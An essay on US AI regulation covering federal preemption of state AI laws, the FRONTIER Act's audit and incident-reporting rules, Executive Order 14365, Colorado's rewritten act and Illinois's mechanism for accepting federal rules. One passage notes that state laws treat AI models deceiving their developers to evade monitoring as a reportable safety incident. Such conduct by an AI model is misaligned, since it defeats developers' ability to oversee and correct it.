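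In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors argue that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". That is a good reason for national rules, but it doesn't show that only one body should enforce them. National rules may not produce a single federal regulator either. According to a summary from Senator Blackburn's office, one bill would override state laws on catastrophic risk but have the FTC write rules on safeguards and the Department of Homeland Security collect incident reports.

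The premises about cost and conflict mostly support a single set of rules. They support a single enforcer only for decisions such as shutting down a model, where two officials can't sensibly both have the final word.

### What states learn from one another

States can try different policies and copy what works. After the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, bills in several states moved from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California then passed a milder law, New York enacted a similar one, and Illinois added an audit requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories for AI legislation.

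A single early rule can preserve a mistake. All three state laws cover models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, but the June draft left them out of its definition of a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act restored them in July. If Congress had passed the draft unchanged, developers might have had no duty to report such deception, and for three years states could have struggled to restore one.

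But it is hard to claim both that the state laws are cheap to follow because they are nearly identical and that they are valuable experiments, since near copies don't teach much. Illinois does differ by requiring an audit, but comparing it with California won't show whether the audit works, because the same few developers operate in both states. If the audit makes a developer more careful, Californians benefit too. Hiring laws make better experiments, since researchers could compare employers in a state that requires audits with similar employers in one that doesn't.

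### The fight over preemption

Preemption means federal law displaces state law. Congress has repeatedly considered it for AI but has not yet enacted it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Donald Trump then tried other means, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

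He is right that the order doesn't displace any state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and showing that it differs from other states' laws isn't enough. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were outside California.

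On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that existing federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and even if the FTC adopted it, a court wouldn't have to accept its legal theory.

This campaign came closest to a ruling in Colorado. The state's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, Colorado's legislature rewrote the act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

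The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but businesses had opposed the original act from the start, and Polis had signed it with reservations. The lawsuits did not resolve the legal argument, so another state that passed a similar law would face the same uncertainty.

Congress could settle the question by statute, and its proposals have become narrower:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Status in early December 2026 |
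|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI, at first for ten years | Removed by the Senate on 1 July 2025 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Never introduced as a whole; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on AI developers in three areas, with no end date | Not passed by the House |
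| Revised FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not yet published |

The June draft's clause was narrower than the moratorium but hard to interpret. Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no precedent to follow. "Development" included evaluating a model before release. The clause might therefore have preempted a state rule requiring the CV-screening vendor to test its model for bias before selling it, but it would not have preempted a rule requiring employers to test the same software in use.

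The draft would also have removed some state duties without replacing them. For example, it offered only voluntary federal standards in place of California's requirement that large AI services watermark the images, audio and video they generate. Bullock would accept federal duties on audits, transparency and incidents replacing state duties on the same subjects. He judged the draft harmful overall because it would have removed more than those state duties.

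The Senate is working on its own version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The July text is much closer to the exchange that Bullock wanted. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and reporting safety incidents. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software would survive because those audits don't concern catastrophic risk. State protections for whistleblowers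 would probably survive too, which matters because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

The bill doesn't define "new". If the word covers any duty beyond the federal ones, the Illinois audit could not continue in its present form. If it covers only duties that states create after the federal law passes, all three state frontier laws might survive. The first reading better fits the sponsors' aim of one national standard, but a company and a state would have good reason to litigate the word's meaning.

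The preemption clause also covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace state law. Suppose a large retailer's AI laboratory trains a frontier model after spending $600 million on AI over three years. Illinois requires an audit because the whole group's revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill doesn't, because the spending is below $1 billion. But the clause protects AI developers of any size, so on the broader reading of "new", Illinois could not require the audit either.

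The bill gives private people no right to sue developers for violating it. It leaves ordinary negligence claims in place, since negligence law applies to everyone. A state might try to let its residents sue over breaches of the federal duties, on the theory that a new remedy isn't a new obligation, and the bill doesn't address that possibility.

A licensed auditor, or IVO, would be immune from federal and state claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had assessed, with one exception. People who were seriously physically injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue the IVO in federal court for wilful misconduct, under a definition borrowed from the law that shields makers of emergency vaccines. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They couldn't demand the IVO's documents until it had had a chance to seek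 dismissal and the judge had ruled on any such request.

An IVO that carelessly missed a danger would therefore owe the victims nothing. This immunity, which compliance auditors don't get, solves the problem of uninsurable liability, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as almost the only deterrent to careless assessments.

Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and the bill's main Democratic sponsor now wants a weaker form of preemption. Trahan's November outline proposes floor preemption, which would displace only state laws that are less protective than the federal law. Illinois could keep auditing the retailer's laboratory, but industry would still face some of the variation between states that it has been trying to end.

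Under a floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective, and that can be difficult. Unlike the federal compliance auditor, the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk are misleading, but it lacks the federal auditor's clear right to question staff. A court that compared the two laws as a whole could find either one more protective. If it compared them duty by duty, the developer would have to follow the stricter parts of both. The second method protects the public better, and one auditor could probably cover both sets of duties in a single visit.

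### Coordination without a single enforcer

The Illinois act has a mechanism for accepting federal rules voluntarily. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, it works in four steps:

1. The state's emergency management agency decides that a federal law or guidance document is roughly as strict as the Illinois act, and lists it on its website.
2. A developer declares that it will comply with the listed federal rules instead.
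3. As long as the developer meets those rules, Illinois treats it as complying with the state act. The federal rules don't have to include a report to Illinois.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates the Illinois act, and the state's attorney general can sue.

Under the last step, the developer follows one rulebook, but Illinois can still act if federal officials do nothing. If the federal rules become too weak, the agency must update its guidance.

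The clause accepts only federal rules, so a developer can't satisfy Illinois by complying with New York's law. It also requires the federal audit to cover how the developer reports incidents, which the Illinois audit doesn't clearly cover. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit examines whether the developer followed its own plan, including its plan for handling incidents. The agency would have to decide whether that was close enough to meet the clause's requirement on incident reporting.

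The FRONTIER Act would instead let a state attorney general opt in and then receive the incident reports that developers file with the federal government. In the warehouse example, the developer would file one report with the Under Secretary, and every participating attorney general could read it. Any of them could sue for the federal penalty or for an injunction after notifying federal officials, who could join the case.

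Federal lawsuits would take priority:

- If the U.S. attorney general sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations while that case was pending.
- If a state sued first, the court would pause its case as soon as the U.S. attorney general brought one over the same violations.
- If the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits, the state's case could resume.

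This prevents the company from fighting federal and state officials over the same report at once. But a federal official friendly to the developer could sue it and accept a court-approved settlement of $10,000. The company would then argue that the settlement was binding and that the states could not continue. A judge could guard against this by hearing the participating states before approving a settlement. The bill lets the U.S. attorney general intervene in a state's case but doesn't give states the right to intervene in a federal one.

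The rules don't stop several states from suing over the same violation. Ten attorneys general could each seek $1 million a day. The company would reply that the bill sets one maximum per violation, no matter who collects the penalty, and that seems the fairer reading. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the maximum applies to all penalties combined and by sending parallel cases to one judge.

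Private lawsuits need separate arrangements. A federal panel can already send similar federal cases to one judge for the stages before trial, though it can't move cases out of state courts. The AI Civil Rights Act's 60-day notice to the FTC and the state attorney general would give officials time to join a lawsuit. A court could also briefly pause a private case while a regulator finished an investigation, as long as an inactive regulator couldn't prolong the pause.

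Mutual recognition would do the most to reduce the cost of auditing hiring tools. Each state would accept an audit done for another if it covered the same questions, and would ask only for what was missing. Suppose the CV-screening vendor buys one broad audit for $168,000 and three supplements for $10,000 each. It would pay $198,000 in total, or about 5% of revenue, instead of $672,000 for four separate audits. The states would need compatible definitions of basic matters, such as the selection rate and which applicants to count, but not identical laws. California's registry of auditors could help other states decide whose reports to trust.

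If states accept each other's audits, companies may look for the most lenient state and use its audit everywhere. EU countries already recognise certificates from each other's notified bodies, and a German body's certificate helped the French maker PIP sell defective breast implants in many countries. A state that accepts another's audits should therefore keep the power to see the working papers, repeat some of the tests and reject an auditor whose results prove unreliable.
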